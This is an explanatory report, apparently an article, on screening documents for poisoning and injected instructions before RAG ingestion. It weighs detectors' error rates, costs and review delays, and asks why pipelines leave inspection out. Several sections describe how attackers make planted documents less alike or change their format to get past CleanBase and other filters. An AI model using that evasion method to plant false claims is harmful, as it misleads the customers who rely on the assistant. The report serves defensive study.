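1 − (1 − p)^(k(k−1)/2)

Here *p* is the chance that the similarity of two unrelated documents exceeds the threshold. If similarities followed a bell curve, about 0.6% would lie more than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With *k* = 10, the formula then gives 24%, more than ten times the measured rate. For a collection with 500 malicious documents, the rest of the limit raises it far above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The true value of *p* is probably much smaller, because CleanBase calculates the threshold from documents that are close neighbours, but the measured rates are still a better guide than the proof.

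### Groups smaller than three

One or two malicious documents can't form a clique of three on their own, so CleanBase doesn't detect them unless a harmless document is similar enough to complete the clique. CleanBase would then flag the harmless document too. On FiQA, Jin and colleagues found that CleanBase did not weaken an attack that planted one or two documents per question.

The CleanBase paper argues that attackers who use fewer documents to avoid detection succeed less often. In its tests, cutting the number of PoisonedRAG documents from five to two per question lowered the attack's success rate on FiQA from 42% to 29% with no defence in place. But newer attacks are built to work with one document, and ToxicRAG, by Lu and colleagues, usually succeeded that way in small collections. An attacker who switched to such a method could avoid CleanBase and might succeed nearly as often.

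The same limit affects a company that adds documents continuously. Jin and colleagues describe CleanBase as a way to clean a collection before anyone uses it. If the seller posts his claim once a week and the company's crawler collects each post, the first two will be in the index before a third completes the group. CleanBase could then flag all three, but by that time the assistant may have been quoting the first post for two weeks.

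### Attackers who know about the check

An attacker who knows how a detector works can try to write documents that it won't flag. Jin and colleagues tested this by making the planted documents less similar to one another. Three documents form a clique only if all three links between them survive. If each link independently has a 90% chance of surviving, the clique survives 73% of the time, but this falls to 12.5% if each link has a 50% chance. A moderate drop in similarity can therefore break up many groups.

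| What the attacker knows | Malicious documents missed | Attack success without CleanBase | Attack success with CleanBase |
|---|---|---|---|
| How CleanBase works | 20.3% | 46.8% | 20.0% |
| How it works, its settings and the whole RAG system | 96.1% | 38.7% | 37.3% |

Before the attackers adapted, the same two attacks succeeded 52.7% and 48.8% of the time with no defence. Making the documents less alike lowered these undefended success rates by 6 and 10 percentage points. CleanBase still blocked more than half the attacks of the less informed attacker, but it made almost no difference against the one who knew everything. A company that uses CleanBase has good reason to keep its settings private, including its choice of embedding model.

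Mohanty and colleagues had a worse result with their own filter. Their system checks the wording of each document at ingestion, reranks the retrieved passages by how far it trusts them, and has three language models vote on the answer. It cut the success rate of the original PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%. The researchers then changed the format of the poisoned documents but not the false claims in them. All 500 documents passed the ingestion filter, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time against the full system, compared with 56% with no defence.

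Adapting to the defence again weakened the attack, whose success rate without the defence fell from 79% to 56%. But a company that had seen only the first test would have believed it had nearly eliminated the problem. Mohanty and colleagues deserve credit for publishing the second test, which many papers on defences leave out. Fomin says his evaluation doesn't cover attackers who adapt, and cites Nasr and colleagues, who bypassed twelve recent defences against injections and jailbreaks.

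### Instructions and falsehoods

A detector can find an injected instruction from the document's text alone. This can still be difficult in documents such as installation notes, which are full of commands. The detector has to distinguish "replace the cartridge", which is meant for the customer, from "recommend this repair firm", which is meant for the assistant. A careful reader could usually do this without any other information, so it's reasonable to expect detectors to improve.

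False claims are different, because whether a claim is true can depend on facts outside the document. Suppose the filter company redesigns its cartridge in March so that it lasts three years. The sentence "The cartridge lasts three years" is false in February and true in April, with the same wording. A detector that reads only the document must classify the sentence the same way in both months, so it will be wrong in one of them. Better training wouldn't help, because the detector would still lack information about the cartridge itself.

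Detectors catch some false documents, but through features other than the falsehood itself. CleanBase catches false claims that an attacker has repeated, and a perplexity filter catches false claims that are badly written. An attacker can remove these features and keep the claim. A ToxicRAG document, for example, contains no instruction and can work on its own.

### Evidence from outside the document

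A fact-checking step might extract claims from the customer's notes, such as "the replacement interval is three years", and compare each one with a source the company trusts. The manual gives six months, so the step would report a conflict and could quarantine the notes.

Mohanty and colleagues describe two systems that check the claims in documents. RAGShield extracts claims and compares figures with a register compiled from several sources. It is meant to catch false edits by insiders. In Cordon-MAS, one AI agent turns retrieved documents into a list of claims and another checks the claims against each other. The model that writes the answer receives only the claims that pass, not the original text. Cordon-MAS runs these checks when someone asks a question, but a company could run similar ones at ingestion.

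A conflict shows that at least one document is wrong, but not which one. If the company announces its redesigned cartridge before it has updated the manual, the check will flag the true announcement for contradicting the outdated manual. ToxicRAG exploits this uncertainty by presenting its false answer as a recent correction. Trusting the newest document would let the attack through, and trusting the oldest would keep the index permanently out of date.

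The evidence also has to be independent of the attacker. If the fact-checking step searches the knowledge base the company is trying to protect, one planted document can confirm another. A web search might find the seller's forum posts. Asking several language models doesn't help if they all read the same material. Mohanty and colleagues measured agreement of 0.96 among their three models, where 1 is unanimous, while the attack succeeded nearly 99% of the time. The models agreed because the same poisoned passages had misled all of them.

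When documents conflict, provenance (the record of who wrote a document and how it reached the company) helps decide which to believe. A real announcement about the cartridge would come from the company's engineers, so a customer's upload that announces a new interval is suspect however well it reads. This check also works against a single false document. ToxicRAG documents name several authorities that supposedly support the false answer, and a checker could look for the statement on those authorities' websites.

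However, provenance shows only where a claim came from. A trusted engineer can mistype a number, and an attacker who takes over an employee's account gains the trust given to that employee. A strict provenance rule would also reject useful information, since customers may be the first to notice that a new batch of cartridges leaks.

There is less evidence about checks for false claims than about injection detectors. Lu and colleagues call for more research on factual consistency and provenance, but they tested no defences against their own attack. In the RAG security literature that Mu and colleagues mapped, 28.4% of the work concerns data poisoning attacks and 14.9% concerns general defence frameworks. A company that builds a fact-checking step will probably have to measure the error rates itself.

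The software will have nothing to compare some claims with. If the customer's notes say that the cartridge also fits another manufacturer's housing, and no manual mentions that housing, the software has no conflict to report. The company can leave the claim out, index it with a label saying a customer wrote it, or ask an engineer to try the cartridge in the housing.

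## What does inspection cost in time, money and lost documents?

Running a detector takes little time or money. The detectors that Jin and colleagues timed take well under a second per document, and hosted filters charge roughly $100 to $1,500 to scan a million short documents. False positives are a bigger burden. In a big collection, even a fairly accurate detector flags thousands of harmless documents, which the company must either pay people to review or leave out of the index.

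### Throughput and delay

Throughput is the number of documents a pipeline finishes in a given time. Cost per document is total spending divided by the number of documents processed. Indexing delay is the time before a single document becomes retrievable, which neither of the other two measures captures.

A pipeline can't finish documents faster than its slowest stage. Suppose the filter company's extractor handles 50 documents a second, its injection detector 2, and its embedding model 200. Then

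throughput = min(50, 2, 200) = 2 documents a second

The detector limits the pipeline's speed, so a faster embedding model would not help. If the company ran the detector on ten machines, the whole pipeline would handle 20 documents a second. The computing cost would stay about the same, because ten machines running for two hours cost as much as one machine running for twenty.

Extra machines don't shorten the check on a single document, though. If the detector takes half a second to check the customer's installation notes, it takes that long whether the company has one machine or ten. The company could split a long file and check the parts at the same time, but then no machine would examine the whole file.

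A half-second delay rarely matters to a company that syncs once a day, because a new file may already wait hours for the next sync. It matters much more to a financial news service that wants reports in its index within seconds.

### Runtimes of three detectors

Jin and colleagues timed their three detectors on FiQA, a collection of 57,638 financial documents. The last column of the table scales two of the results to the 2.68 million documents in Natural Questions, assuming the same hardware and document length.

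| Detector | Time for 57,638 documents | Documents per second | Time for 2.68 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanBase | 1 minute | about 960 | does not scale in proportion |
| PromptGuard | 13 minutes | 74 | about 10 hours |
| DataSentinel | 614 minutes | 1.6 | about 20 days |

The paper doesn't name the hardware behind these times, so the ratios between detectors are more useful than the times. CleanBase's time is rounded to a whole minute, so its speed could be anywhere from about 640 to 1,900 documents a second.

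At an assumed price of $1 per machine-hour, inspecting the larger collection would cost about $10 with PromptGuard and about $480 with DataSentinel. Using twenty machines would cut DataSentinel's time from 20 days to one. Jin and colleagues didn't have that much computing power, so they estimated DataSentinel's false positive rate on their three collections with millions of documents from a sample of 5,000.

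Inspecting daily changes takes much less time than inspecting the first load. If 10,000 documents arrive or change each day, PromptGuard takes a little over two minutes to check them and DataSentinel just under two hours. A detector that is far too slow for the first load could therefore still be fast enough for daily updates.

### Comparing documents with one another

PromptGuard and DataSentinel read each document separately, so twice as many documents take twice as long. CleanBase looks for groups of similar documents, and the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the collection. With *n* documents there are

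n(n − 1) / 2

pairs. FiQA has about 1.7 billion, while Natural Questions has about 3.6 trillion. The larger collection has 47 times as many documents but over 2,100 times as many pairs.

CleanBase's runtime of one minute on FiQA could therefore grow to anywhere between 47 minutes, if it increased in proportion to the number of documents, and about 36 hours, if it increased in proportion to the number of pairs. Most of the runtime is spent finding each document's nearest neighbours, which Jin and colleagues say standard techniques can speed up. These techniques typically avoid comparing every pair, but they sometimes miss a close neighbour. A missed neighbour could break up a group of malicious documents, so saving time this way might raise the false negative rate.

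Limiting each document to its ten nearest neighbours also makes the search for groups possible, because it leaves at most 27 million links in Natural Questions. When the researchers replaced this limit with a very strict similarity threshold, 2.34 billion links remained, too many to search in a reasonable time.

A company wouldn't have to repeat all this work every night, as long as it kept the old embeddings. Comparing 10,000 new documents with 2.68 million old ones takes about 27 billion comparisons, less than 1% of the full number.

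### Filtering at every question

Some defences filter documents after retrieval, so they add computing time to every question. Jin and colleagues measured two of these on an RTX 4090 graphics card. Their RAG system took 8.4 seconds per question with an ordinary retriever and 19.9 seconds with TrustRAG, which groups the retrieved documents and uses a language model to remove conflicting information. ReliabilityRAG took 162.9 seconds because it generates a separate answer from each retrieved document and compares the answers.

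If the filter company's assistant handled 1,000 questions a day, TrustRAG would add more than three hours of computing daily and about 11 seconds to each customer's wait. A ten-hour PromptGuard scan takes as much computing as about three days of TrustRAG, and no customer waits for it. For a huge archive that hardly anyone consults, filtering at each question could take less computing than scanning every document.

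### How often a flag is right

CleanBase's error rates on Natural Questions look good at first. It wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless documents and missed 9.6% of the malicious ones from the version of PoisonedRAG whose attacker doesn't know the retriever. But the test collection held only 500 malicious documents (five for each of 100 questions) among 2.68 million harmless ones. The share of flags that are right is

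malicious flagged / (malicious flagged + harmless flagged)

CleanBase flagged 452 of 500 malicious documents (90.4%), but it also flagged about 48,300 of 2.68 million harmless ones (1.8%). Only 0.9% of the flagged documents were malicious, so a reviewer would go through more than a hundred harmless documents for each malicious one.

When malicious documents are very rare, a detector that catches most of them and makes few errors on harmless ones still flags far more harmless documents than malicious ones. This is known as the base-rate problem. For half of CleanBase's flags to be correct in this collection, its false positive rate would have to be about 0.017%, or one harmless document in 5,900.

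The detector still saves reviewers time. A flagged document is about 50 times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random, and reviewers can skip more than 98% of the collection. If each document took two minutes to check, the flagged documents would take about 1,600 hours, compared with about 89,000 for the whole collection.

| Detector on Natural Questions | Harmless documents flagged | Malicious documents caught, of 500 | Flags that are right | Review time at two minutes each |
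|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanBase | 48,300 | 452 | 0.9% | 1,600 hours |
| PromptGuard | 963,000 | 481 | 0.05% | 32,100 hours |
| DataSentinel | 18,800 | 4 | 0.02% | 630 hours |

The 1,600 hours amount to about ten months of full-time work for one person. PromptGuard would catch 29 more malicious documents, but reviewing its flags would take 20 times as long. DataSentinel's flags would take the least time to review, but they would include almost no malicious documents.

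The two minutes per document is an assumption. An adult might need about three minutes just to read 750 words, and someone who had to ask an engineer about cartridges would need much longer. But CleanBase flags documents in groups, and if a reviewer could judge five similar documents together in two minutes, the 1,600 hours would fall to about 325.

The proportion of flags that are correct also depends on how many malicious documents there are. An attacker who cares about one question might plant five, and CleanBase would then raise over 10,000 false alarms for each correct flag. If nobody attacks, every flag is a false alarm. But if the filter company had five poisoned pages among 1,000 documents, CleanBase would flag about 18 harmless documents and four or five malicious ones at the same error rates. One person could review those in three quarters of an hour.

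### Waiting for a reviewer

Human review also adds to the indexing delay for the documents it covers. Suppose a company has 10,000 new or changed documents each working day, and a detector flags 1.8% of them, or 180. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each document can clear 240 in an eight-hour day, so the queue stays short.

Now suppose the false positive rate is 4%, as CleanBase's was on HotpotQA. The detector flags 400 documents a day, and the queue grows by 160. After 20 working days, 3,200 documents are waiting. The delay for a newly flagged one is

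documents waiting / documents cleared per day = 3,200 / 240 ≈ 13 working days

The review backlog will keep growing until the company hires a second reviewer, changes the threshold or reviews only some of the documents. A modest increase in the false positive rate can therefore lengthen the delay from hours to weeks.

The average delay for all documents hides how long flagged documents wait. If 98.2% of documents pass within a second and the other 1.8% wait two days, the average is 52 minutes, which describes neither group. The company would learn more by reporting the delay for flagged documents separately.

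Some queued documents may be urgent. If the filter company recalls a faulty cartridge and several dealers copy the notice onto their websites, CleanBase would flag the copies as a coordinated attack. The assistant could not use those pages to mention the recall until a reviewer checked them.

### Deleting what the detector flags

A company can avoid paying for review by deleting every flagged document automatically. Jin and colleagues designed CleanBase to do this, and in their tests it lowered the average success rate of nine attacks across six collections from about 70% to 9%. On Natural Questions, it also deleted about 48,000 harmless documents.

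The first test of the damage from deletions used up to 500 ordinary questions per collection, chosen at random from those that the attacks didn't target. It measured recall, the share of the material with the right answer that the retriever returned. Average recall was 53.9% with nothing deleted, 53.6% after CleanBase's deletions and 48.9% after PromptGuard's. On Natural Questions, CleanBase's deletions didn't change recall.

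However, this test could hardly have detected much damage from CleanBase. Deleting 1.8% of documents at random would remove the answering documents for about nine of 500 questions. In Natural Questions, the retriever found only about half of such documents before any deletions, so recall would fall by roughly one percentage point. The test is more informative about PromptGuard, which deleted over a third of the Natural Questions collection but lowered recall only from 48.4% to 43.6%.

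Deletions can even improve retrieval. On FEVER, a fact-checking collection based on Wikipedia, recall rose from 62.5% to 66.1% after PromptGuard's deletions, probably because some of the deleted passages had kept better ones out of the top five. On SciFact, DataSentinel flagged only about 0.1% of the harmless abstracts, or roughly five, but the share of questions for which the retriever found a right document fell from 85.1% to 74.3%. Such a large drop is hard to explain unless several questions depended on the same abstracts.

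Ordinary questions might not need the deleted documents, so Jin and colleagues ran a second test. They pooled the harmless documents that any of the three detectors had flagged and sampled up to 500 from each collection. For each sampled document, they had GPT-4o-mini write a question that the document answers.

| Documents deleted by | Recall, ordinary questions | Recall, questions about wrongly flagged documents |
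|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 53.9% | 93.8% |
| CleanBase | 53.6% | 85.0% |
| PromptGuard | 48.9% | 10.3% |

The pool exaggerates the gap between PromptGuard's 10.3% and CleanBase's 85.0%. PromptGuard wrongly flagged about 20 times as many documents in Natural Questions as CleanBase did, so most of the questions were about PromptGuard's mistakes, and CleanBase had deleted at most about one in 20 of the documents in the pool. CleanBase's recall fell from 95.2% to 80.8% on ArguAna, where its mistakes made up more of the pool.

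A fairer test of CleanBase would use only questions about the documents it deleted. The retriever can't return those documents, so the system could answer only if another document contained the same information. Jin and colleagues argue that one usually does, because these collections contain a lot of repetition. Many facts on Wikipedia do appear on several pages, but a company may have only one document that gives the maximum pressure for an old filter housing.

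CleanBase's mistakes may also lose more information than random ones. Because it flags whole groups of documents, it can delete every copy of a dealer's product description, when keeping any one copy would have been enough.

The effect on answers looks small in the paper, but the paper's measure of accuracy is weak. The researchers converted the system's answer and a reference answer into embeddings and measured how similar they were. In the second test, the score was 83.4 with nothing deleted, 82.8 after CleanBase's deletions and 73.8 after PromptGuard's, even though PromptGuard had removed the source for about nine questions in ten. An answer can evidently score well without being right. "The cartridge lasts three years" would probably score quite high against "The cartridge lasts six months", because the subject and most of the words are the same.

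A lost document is also harder for a company to notice than an attack. When the document that answers a question is missing, the assistant may respond that it has no answer, and nobody has a reason to connect this with a deletion months earlier. Quarantining documents instead of deleting them requires storage and review time, but the company can get them back.

### The price of a million documents

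Suppose a company loads a million documents of 1,000 tokens each, or a billion tokens in all, then adds or changes 10,000 documents a day. English text has about four characters per token, so each document has about 4,000 characters.

The company pays for embedding whether or not it inspects its documents. OpenAI charges $0.02 per million tokens for its smaller embedding model and $0.13 for its larger one, according to its *text-embedding-3-large* page. The initial load of a billion tokens therefore costs $20 or $130, and a little more if neighbouring chunks overlap.

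Google's hosted filter checks text for injections, sensitive data and malicious links. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor*, the first 2 million tokens a month are free and each million after that costs $0.10. Scanning the first load would cost about $100. Google promotes the service for screening prompts and responses, but a company could also send documents through the filter's interface. A subscription to Google's Security Command Center includes 3 billion tokens a month, enough to scan the whole collection three times.

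Amazon and Microsoft charge by text length. In December 2024, Amazon cut the price of its content filters to $0.15 per 1,000 "text units" (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024)). AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing*, the list for its separate European cloud, defines a unit as up to 1,000 characters and gives a higher price of about €0.26 per 1,000 units. At four units per document, the first load costs $600 at the American price or about €1,035 at the European one. Microsoft bills its injection detector, Prompt Shields, in records of the same size. Turbo360, which sells software for managing Azure costs, gives the price as $0.38 per 1,000 records, or $1,520 for the first load.

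Both companies round up to whole units, so the bill depends on how a builder sends the text. Amazon's default chunks of 300 tokens have about 1,200 characters, which count as two units. A document of 1,000 tokens makes four chunks because they overlap, so checking it chunk by chunk uses eight units, twice as many as checking it whole. Checking by chunk also gives the filter less context.

A small language model can also act as a judge. Google describes Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as its most cost-efficient model, and Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026) lists it at $0.25 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. If each request includes 200 tokens of instructions and the model replies in 20, the first load costs $330. Longer replies would soon cost more than processing the input. Google bills thinking tokens as output, so if the judge used 500 of them per document, the total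 would rise to $1,080.

Scans that need character recognition cost more. Redress Compliance's *Why AWS Holds the Information Advantage on AI Pricing* gives a price of $1.50 per 1,000 pages for Amazon Textract, or $3,000 for a million two-page documents. This is only a rough guide, because the consultancy labels it the price of extracting forms, which may be a mistake. Having a vision model read page images is also expensive. Li finds that extracting the text of an Office file costs roughly a hundredth as much, and that the gap widens as documents get longer.

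The table compares these prices with the cost of human review. It assumes that a reviewer costs $30 an hour and spends two minutes on each flagged document, and that the detector flags 1.8% of documents.

| Step | First load of 1,000,000 documents | Each day, 10,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding, OpenAI's smaller model | $20 | $0.20 |
| Embedding, OpenAI's larger model | $130 | $1.30 |
| Google's Model Armor | $100 | $1 |
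| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as judge | $330 | $3.30 |
| Amazon's content filters | $600 | $6 |
| Microsoft's Prompt Shields | $1,520 | $15.20 |
| Character recognition on every page | $3,000 | $30 |
| Human review of flagged documents | $18,000 | $180 |

Every automated filter in the table costs more than embedding with the cheaper model, so inspection can multiply the cost of ingestion. The total is still small, because even Prompt Shields adds only about 0.15 cents per document.

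Human review costs far more. The full cost of inspecting a document is

scan price + share flagged × cost of one review

If Model Armor scans each document for $0.0001, flags 1.8% of them, and each flag takes a $1 review, inspection costs about 1.8 cents per document ($0.0001 + 0.018 × $1), nearly all of it for the reviewer. Halving the false alarms would save 0.9 cents per document, 90 times the price of the scan. A company that plans to review every flag is therefore usually better off with the detector that raises fewer false alarms than with the cheaper one, provided it catches as many attacks.

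The 1.8% is CleanBase's rate on Wikipedia passages, and a hosted filter's rate on a company's own files could be higher or lower. In Fomin's test of language-model judges, the best usable prompt flagged 3.5% of harmless texts. At that rate, review would cost about $35,000, on top of the $330 to run the judge.

### Faster or cheaper

Several providers sell slower processing at a discount. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service pricing overview* lists language models at half price for customers who can wait up to 24 hours for results. A discount of that size would reduce the $330 bill for the judge to $165. Slower processing makes sense for a first load that takes days anyway. For daily changes, it would save less than $2 a day and could add a day to the indexing delay.

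The speed of a hosted filter depends on the time per call and on how many calls the provider allows at once. If each call took 0.3 seconds, for example, a million calls would take about 83 hours one at a time, or less than two hours with 50 running at once. A company would have to measure the real time per call with its own files.

Long documents can take more time to inspect than a builder expects. AISIX, software that passes requests to AI services, can check text with Microsoft's filter. According to *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, a part of its documentation, AISIX sends the filter at most 10,000 characters per call and makes the calls one after another. A manual of 400,000 characters therefore needs 40 calls, which would take 12 seconds at 0.3 seconds each. The time limit applies to each call separately, so a very long file can hold up a queue without exceeding it. By default,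 AISIX blocks a request if the filter fails or doesn't respond in time. An ingestion pipeline with the same rule would stop indexing during an outage at Microsoft, while one that let documents through would index them all unchecked.

A company may also have to pay to scan the same documents more than once. AWS automatically updates the models behind its filters, partly to address new kinds of attack, but documents that an older model passed don't benefit until the company scans them again. With Model Armor, rescanning the million documents every month would cost about $1,200 a year. Reviewing the new flags could cost much more, because any change in the model can cause it to flag harmless documents that passed before. If each rescan wrongly flagged 0.1% of the collection for the first time, reviewers would spend about 33 hours a month on documents the assistant was already using.

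## Why do pipelines leave inspection out?

The best-documented reasons are that framework makers leave builders to handle hostile documents, and that the filters in published designs mostly check questions, answers or retrieved passages. RAG also resembles an older technology, enterprise search, whose designers had little reason to expect hostile documents. Detector errors are a good reason not to delete files automatically, but they don't justify skipping inspection. There is little evidence that builders leave out checks to keep their indexes up to date.

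The evidence is indirect, because there seems to be no published study in which builders explain why they don't inspect documents. Design documents, security policies and interviews about RAG in general show what builders worry about and whom they hold responsible, but their reasons for skipping inspection mostly have to be inferred.

### Designs from enterprise search

Enterprise search software helps employees find documents inside their organisation. Like RAG ingestion, it gathers files from many systems, extracts the text and builds an index. Hawking's textbook chapter *Enterprise Search* describes the gathering stage mostly in terms of permissions, coverage and freshness. He says one big difference from web search is that nobody inside an organisation earns money by spamming. He also considers it safe for an internal server to give the search engine a list of its changed pages. A site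 owner on the open web could presumably abuse that arrangement.

ACM Queue's *Enterprise Search*, written in 2004 by staff of the search company Verity, makes the same assumption. It describes intranets as "essentially spam-free" and recommends using page titles and link text for ranking, since nobody has a reason to doctor them. It also recommends filtering documents before indexing, but the aim is to remove outdated, irrelevant and duplicate material, and advertisements on external pages.

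Later accounts describe similar problems. *The State of Technology for Digital Archiving* (2014) notes that search engines can index material from almost any source, and identifies access control as an occasional problem. *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023) lists the main challenges of enterprise search as scattered data, privacy, a lack of links between pages, and questions that only one document can answer. Neither discussion mentions hostile documents, but both are short, so the omission is weak evidence of what their authors believed.

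CrowdStrike's *Roadmap to Securing Gen AI Apps* compares the RAG ingestion pipeline to a power user, because it needs full access to everything the company wants the assistant to use. In such a design, a document gets into the index because the pipeline has permission to read it.

RAG builders presumably took over the old assumption along with the old design. The assumption was safer in enterprise search, where an employee read the results. An employee who found a customer's odd remark about cartridges could see where it came from and ignore it. A RAG assistant may repeat the remark in its own words, and a customer who reads the answer has much less reason to be suspicious.

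Enterprise indexes have also always contained text written by outsiders. Hawking's definition of enterprise search includes email, and he lists support requests among the records a sales team needs to find. Outsiders could already get text into the index, but they had little to gain from it while only employees read the results.

### Trust in internal documents

Brehme, Dornauer and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry*, interviewed 13 people who had built RAG systems at companies. Participants rated the importance of security at 8.5 out of 10 on average and data protection at 8.9, about as high as answer quality (8.7). But the study defined security and data protection as preventing jailbreaks, leaks and misuse of personal data. Participants specifically worried about users bypassing the model's restrictions and people using the system to collect data about employees.

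One participant, who worked on banking software, considered security less critical when only employees could use a system. This makes sense if the danger comes from the people asking questions, but outsiders may have written some of the documents. Two participants' systems used support tickets, which Brehme and colleagues count as internal documents without saying whether customers wrote any of them.

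An outsider's claim can become an internal document. Suppose the filter company gives customers' uploads a low reliability weight and trusts its own wiki fully. A customer writes in a support ticket that the cartridge lasts three years. A support agent collecting useful answers for colleagues pastes the sentence into a wiki page called "Cartridge questions". The wiki records the agent as the author, and the connector copies that record into the index, so the resulting chunk is labeled as the support team's writing.

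As an upload, the claim had a weight of 0.7, which cut its score from 0.86 to 0.60 and ranked it below the manual, as intended. On the wiki, the same sentence has a weight of 1, so it scores 0.86 and ranks above the manual, which scores 0.84.

The agent meant well and broke no rule, and the customer may have made an honest mistake. An attacker could also get text into the wiki by sending the support desk a helpful-sounding ticket. Nobody seems to have measured how often outside text enters company wikis this way, but copying customers' solutions into a shared page is ordinary support work.

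*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls for retrieval systems that keep a document's provenance through embedding, vector search and prompt construction. This would help when the index would otherwise drop a file's correct label. In the example, the customer's name disappeared when the agent pasted the sentence, before ingestion began, so a system that kept every label would still keep the wrong author.

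The company could ask agents to link to the original ticket, or compare new wiki passages with stored tickets. Comparing the wording would catch the pasted sentence but could miss a paraphrase. A page can also mix an engineer's measurements with customers' guesses, and a single author field can't record both sources.

### Who is supposed to check

A RAG project usually involves a software supplier, a builder who assembles the system, and the documents' owners. Amazon makes its customers responsible for preventing injections in the systems they build, and the developers of open-source frameworks take a similar position.

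In July 2026, LangChain launched a programme for outsiders to report security flaws in its open-source projects. Its rules state that frameworks are "not designed to protect against a model being manipulated through its inputs". LangChain therefore accepts a report of prompt injection only if the injection exploits a flaw in the framework's own code. LangChain's *Security policy* advises developers to follow good security practices and give each application only the permissions it needs.

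LlamaIndex's *Security Policy* for LiteParse, a document parser, does not cover malicious input files because the tool is meant for documents that its users provide themselves. This is reasonable when people run the tool on their own files. But if the filter company put LiteParse behind its upload form, it would be providing documents written by strangers.

A framework maker can fairly argue that inspecting files is the builder's job, because the maker can't know whether a file is an engineer's manual or a customer's complaint. The builder may not know either, if they were only given a folder to connect. The support desk does know, but its manager may not know that the folder feeds an assistant. Each could reasonably believe that someone else checks the files. The policies are direct evidence of the software makers' position, but the confusion between builders and document owners is an inference.

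A discussion about Haystack shows how a check can remain nobody's job even when people agree it would be useful. In *Design partner*, aeris-systems proposed adding injection detection to the framework. Someone replying for the project said this would be relevant to working RAG systems and that a draft with a basic example would be useful. The project thus left the work to the person who had suggested it. That person had built the detector, so the proposal is not independent evidence that Haystack's users wanted one.

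### Filters near the model

*THREAT MODEL*, a design document for the open-source assistant DocsGPT, is the clearest sign that leaving text inspection out of ingestion can be deliberate. It treats uploaded files as a danger to the software that opens them, and lists protections such as file limits and up-to-date parsers. It covers malicious text separately, with measures that include treating retrieved text as untrusted, keeping it apart from the system's instructions, and restricting which tools an agent can use. The developers had evidently considered malicious text and chose to contain it after retrieval.

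Convenience may also be a reason. Protect AI (2024), a security company, published a worked example on LlamaIndex's blog in which an assistant helps choose a caregiver from a set of CVs. An inexperienced candidate has hidden an instruction in white text. Protect AI writes that scanning should ideally happen before ingestion, but its example scans during retrieval "for simplicity". A builder who copied the code would therefore also scan during retrieval instead of before ingestion.

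The retrieval filter is easier to build because it only has to check the three passages that the retriever returns for each question. A filter at ingestion needs somewhere to put rejected files, a way to release the harmless ones, and a rule for documents that change.

*RAGVA* (2025) describes an assistant that the toll-road company Transurban developed for its customers. In its account of ingestion, engineers collect documents from the company's support website, label them, divide the text into chunks, and embed and store the chunks. The guardrails come later, with one set that filters the customer's question and masks personal details, and another that can check the finished answer. The paper notes that an attacker could insert false toll fees, but discusses this as a problem for more adaptive guardrails to solve.

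Transurban kept the details of its development process confidential, so it may inspect its documents without having reported it. The documents also came from its own website, where a planted document is presumably less likely than in a folder of customer uploads.

Some engineers think retrieval is the better place for a filter. One participant in the Haystack discussion argued that the most important point is just before the system assembles the prompt, because that is where a document starts to influence the model. A filter there also covers documents that entered the index before anyone installed a detector. However, it has to run while a customer waits, so there is no time to check with an engineer whether the cartridge really lasts three years.

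### Detector errors and fresh indexes

AWS engineers write in their post on securing ingestion that people can't check every document in a large collection by hand, and that filters that accurately detect misleading information are hard to build. The error rates in published tests, including CleanBase's, support the point about filters.

This is a strong argument against letting a detector delete files unattended, but a poor one against quarantining the few files customers upload each day or removing text that no reader can see. If errors were the main reason for leaving inspection out, we would also expect builders to describe detectors they had tried and abandoned, but Brehme and colleagues report no such case among their participants.

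The evidence that builders skip inspection to keep indexes fresh is even weaker. Study participants said a current knowledge base was particularly important when their work depended on recent information, which gives their companies a reason to avoid a slow review queue. Human review would cause most of that delay, rather than scanning. But none of the interviews, policies or design documents describes a builder who removed a check because it delayed indexing.

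Several participants advised choosing a narrow set of documents for each purpose and leaving out irrelevant material. Preparing documents was one of the participants' main difficulties, mostly because the files came in many formats and from many systems. They already put a lot of effort into documents before indexing them, but that effort went into making the text usable.

Another possible reason is that many of these systems were unfinished. Twelve of the 13 participants rated their projects below level 7 on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 for basic research to 9 for proven systems. Brehme and colleagues observed that companies concentrated on a few requirements to get early results and left others for later. Builders may also postpone inspection, and a prototype can go into use before anyone adds it. The interviews took place between April and June 2025, so many of the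 projects have probably advanced since then.

### Tests that reward good answers

Eight of the 13 participants relied on people to judge whether the system's answers were right. Some added buttons for rating answers, and three counted daily requests to see whether people used the system. Transurban's measures include how closely an answer matches the expected wording, whether the retriever ranks the right passages highly, how often the assistant invents facts, and how satisfied customers are. Neither account includes a count of malicious documents caught.

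Tests like these can make a filter look useless or harmful even when it works. Suppose the filter company's assistant correctly answers 180 of 200 test questions about its manuals. The company then adds an ingestion filter, which wrongly removes documents needed for three of those answers, so the score falls to 177. The filter also blocks ten poisoned pages, but the score doesn't rise because the test doesn't cover their subjects. An engineer who looked only at the score would switch the filter off.

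Some measures can give a successful attack a high score. Faithfulness, one of the measures in *RAGVA*, is how closely an answer agrees with the retrieved text. If the retriever returns only the planted page, the answer "every three years" is fully faithful. Customers may also rate it highly because it is clear and saves them money.

*Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) recommends measuring the attack success rate separately from the quality of retrieval and answers. To measure that rate, a company would have to plant harmless test documents in a copy of its collection and see whether the assistant repeats them. No builder in these studies reports dropping a filter because of a test score, so the effect of such scores on their decisions is an inference. It is plausible because a team has little reason to work on something that never improves its results.

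### What e-mail and web search have

E-mail providers and web search engines screen far more material than almost any company's RAG system, so volume alone can't explain why RAG pipelines lack checks. They also had to start screening early. Hawking's *Challenges in Enterprise Search* lists adversaries among the conditions the web forced search researchers to deal with. In 2000, Andrei Broder, then chief scientist at the search company AltaVista, coined the term "adversarial information retrieval" for research on this problem. Researchers later held workshops on it and published collections of spam pages for testing detectors.

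The table compares typical arrangements. The e-mail column describes common features of large mail services.

| | E-mail filtering | Web search | A company's RAG system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | Large amounts of spam every day | Many pages doctored to rank higher | Often none that anyone has identified |
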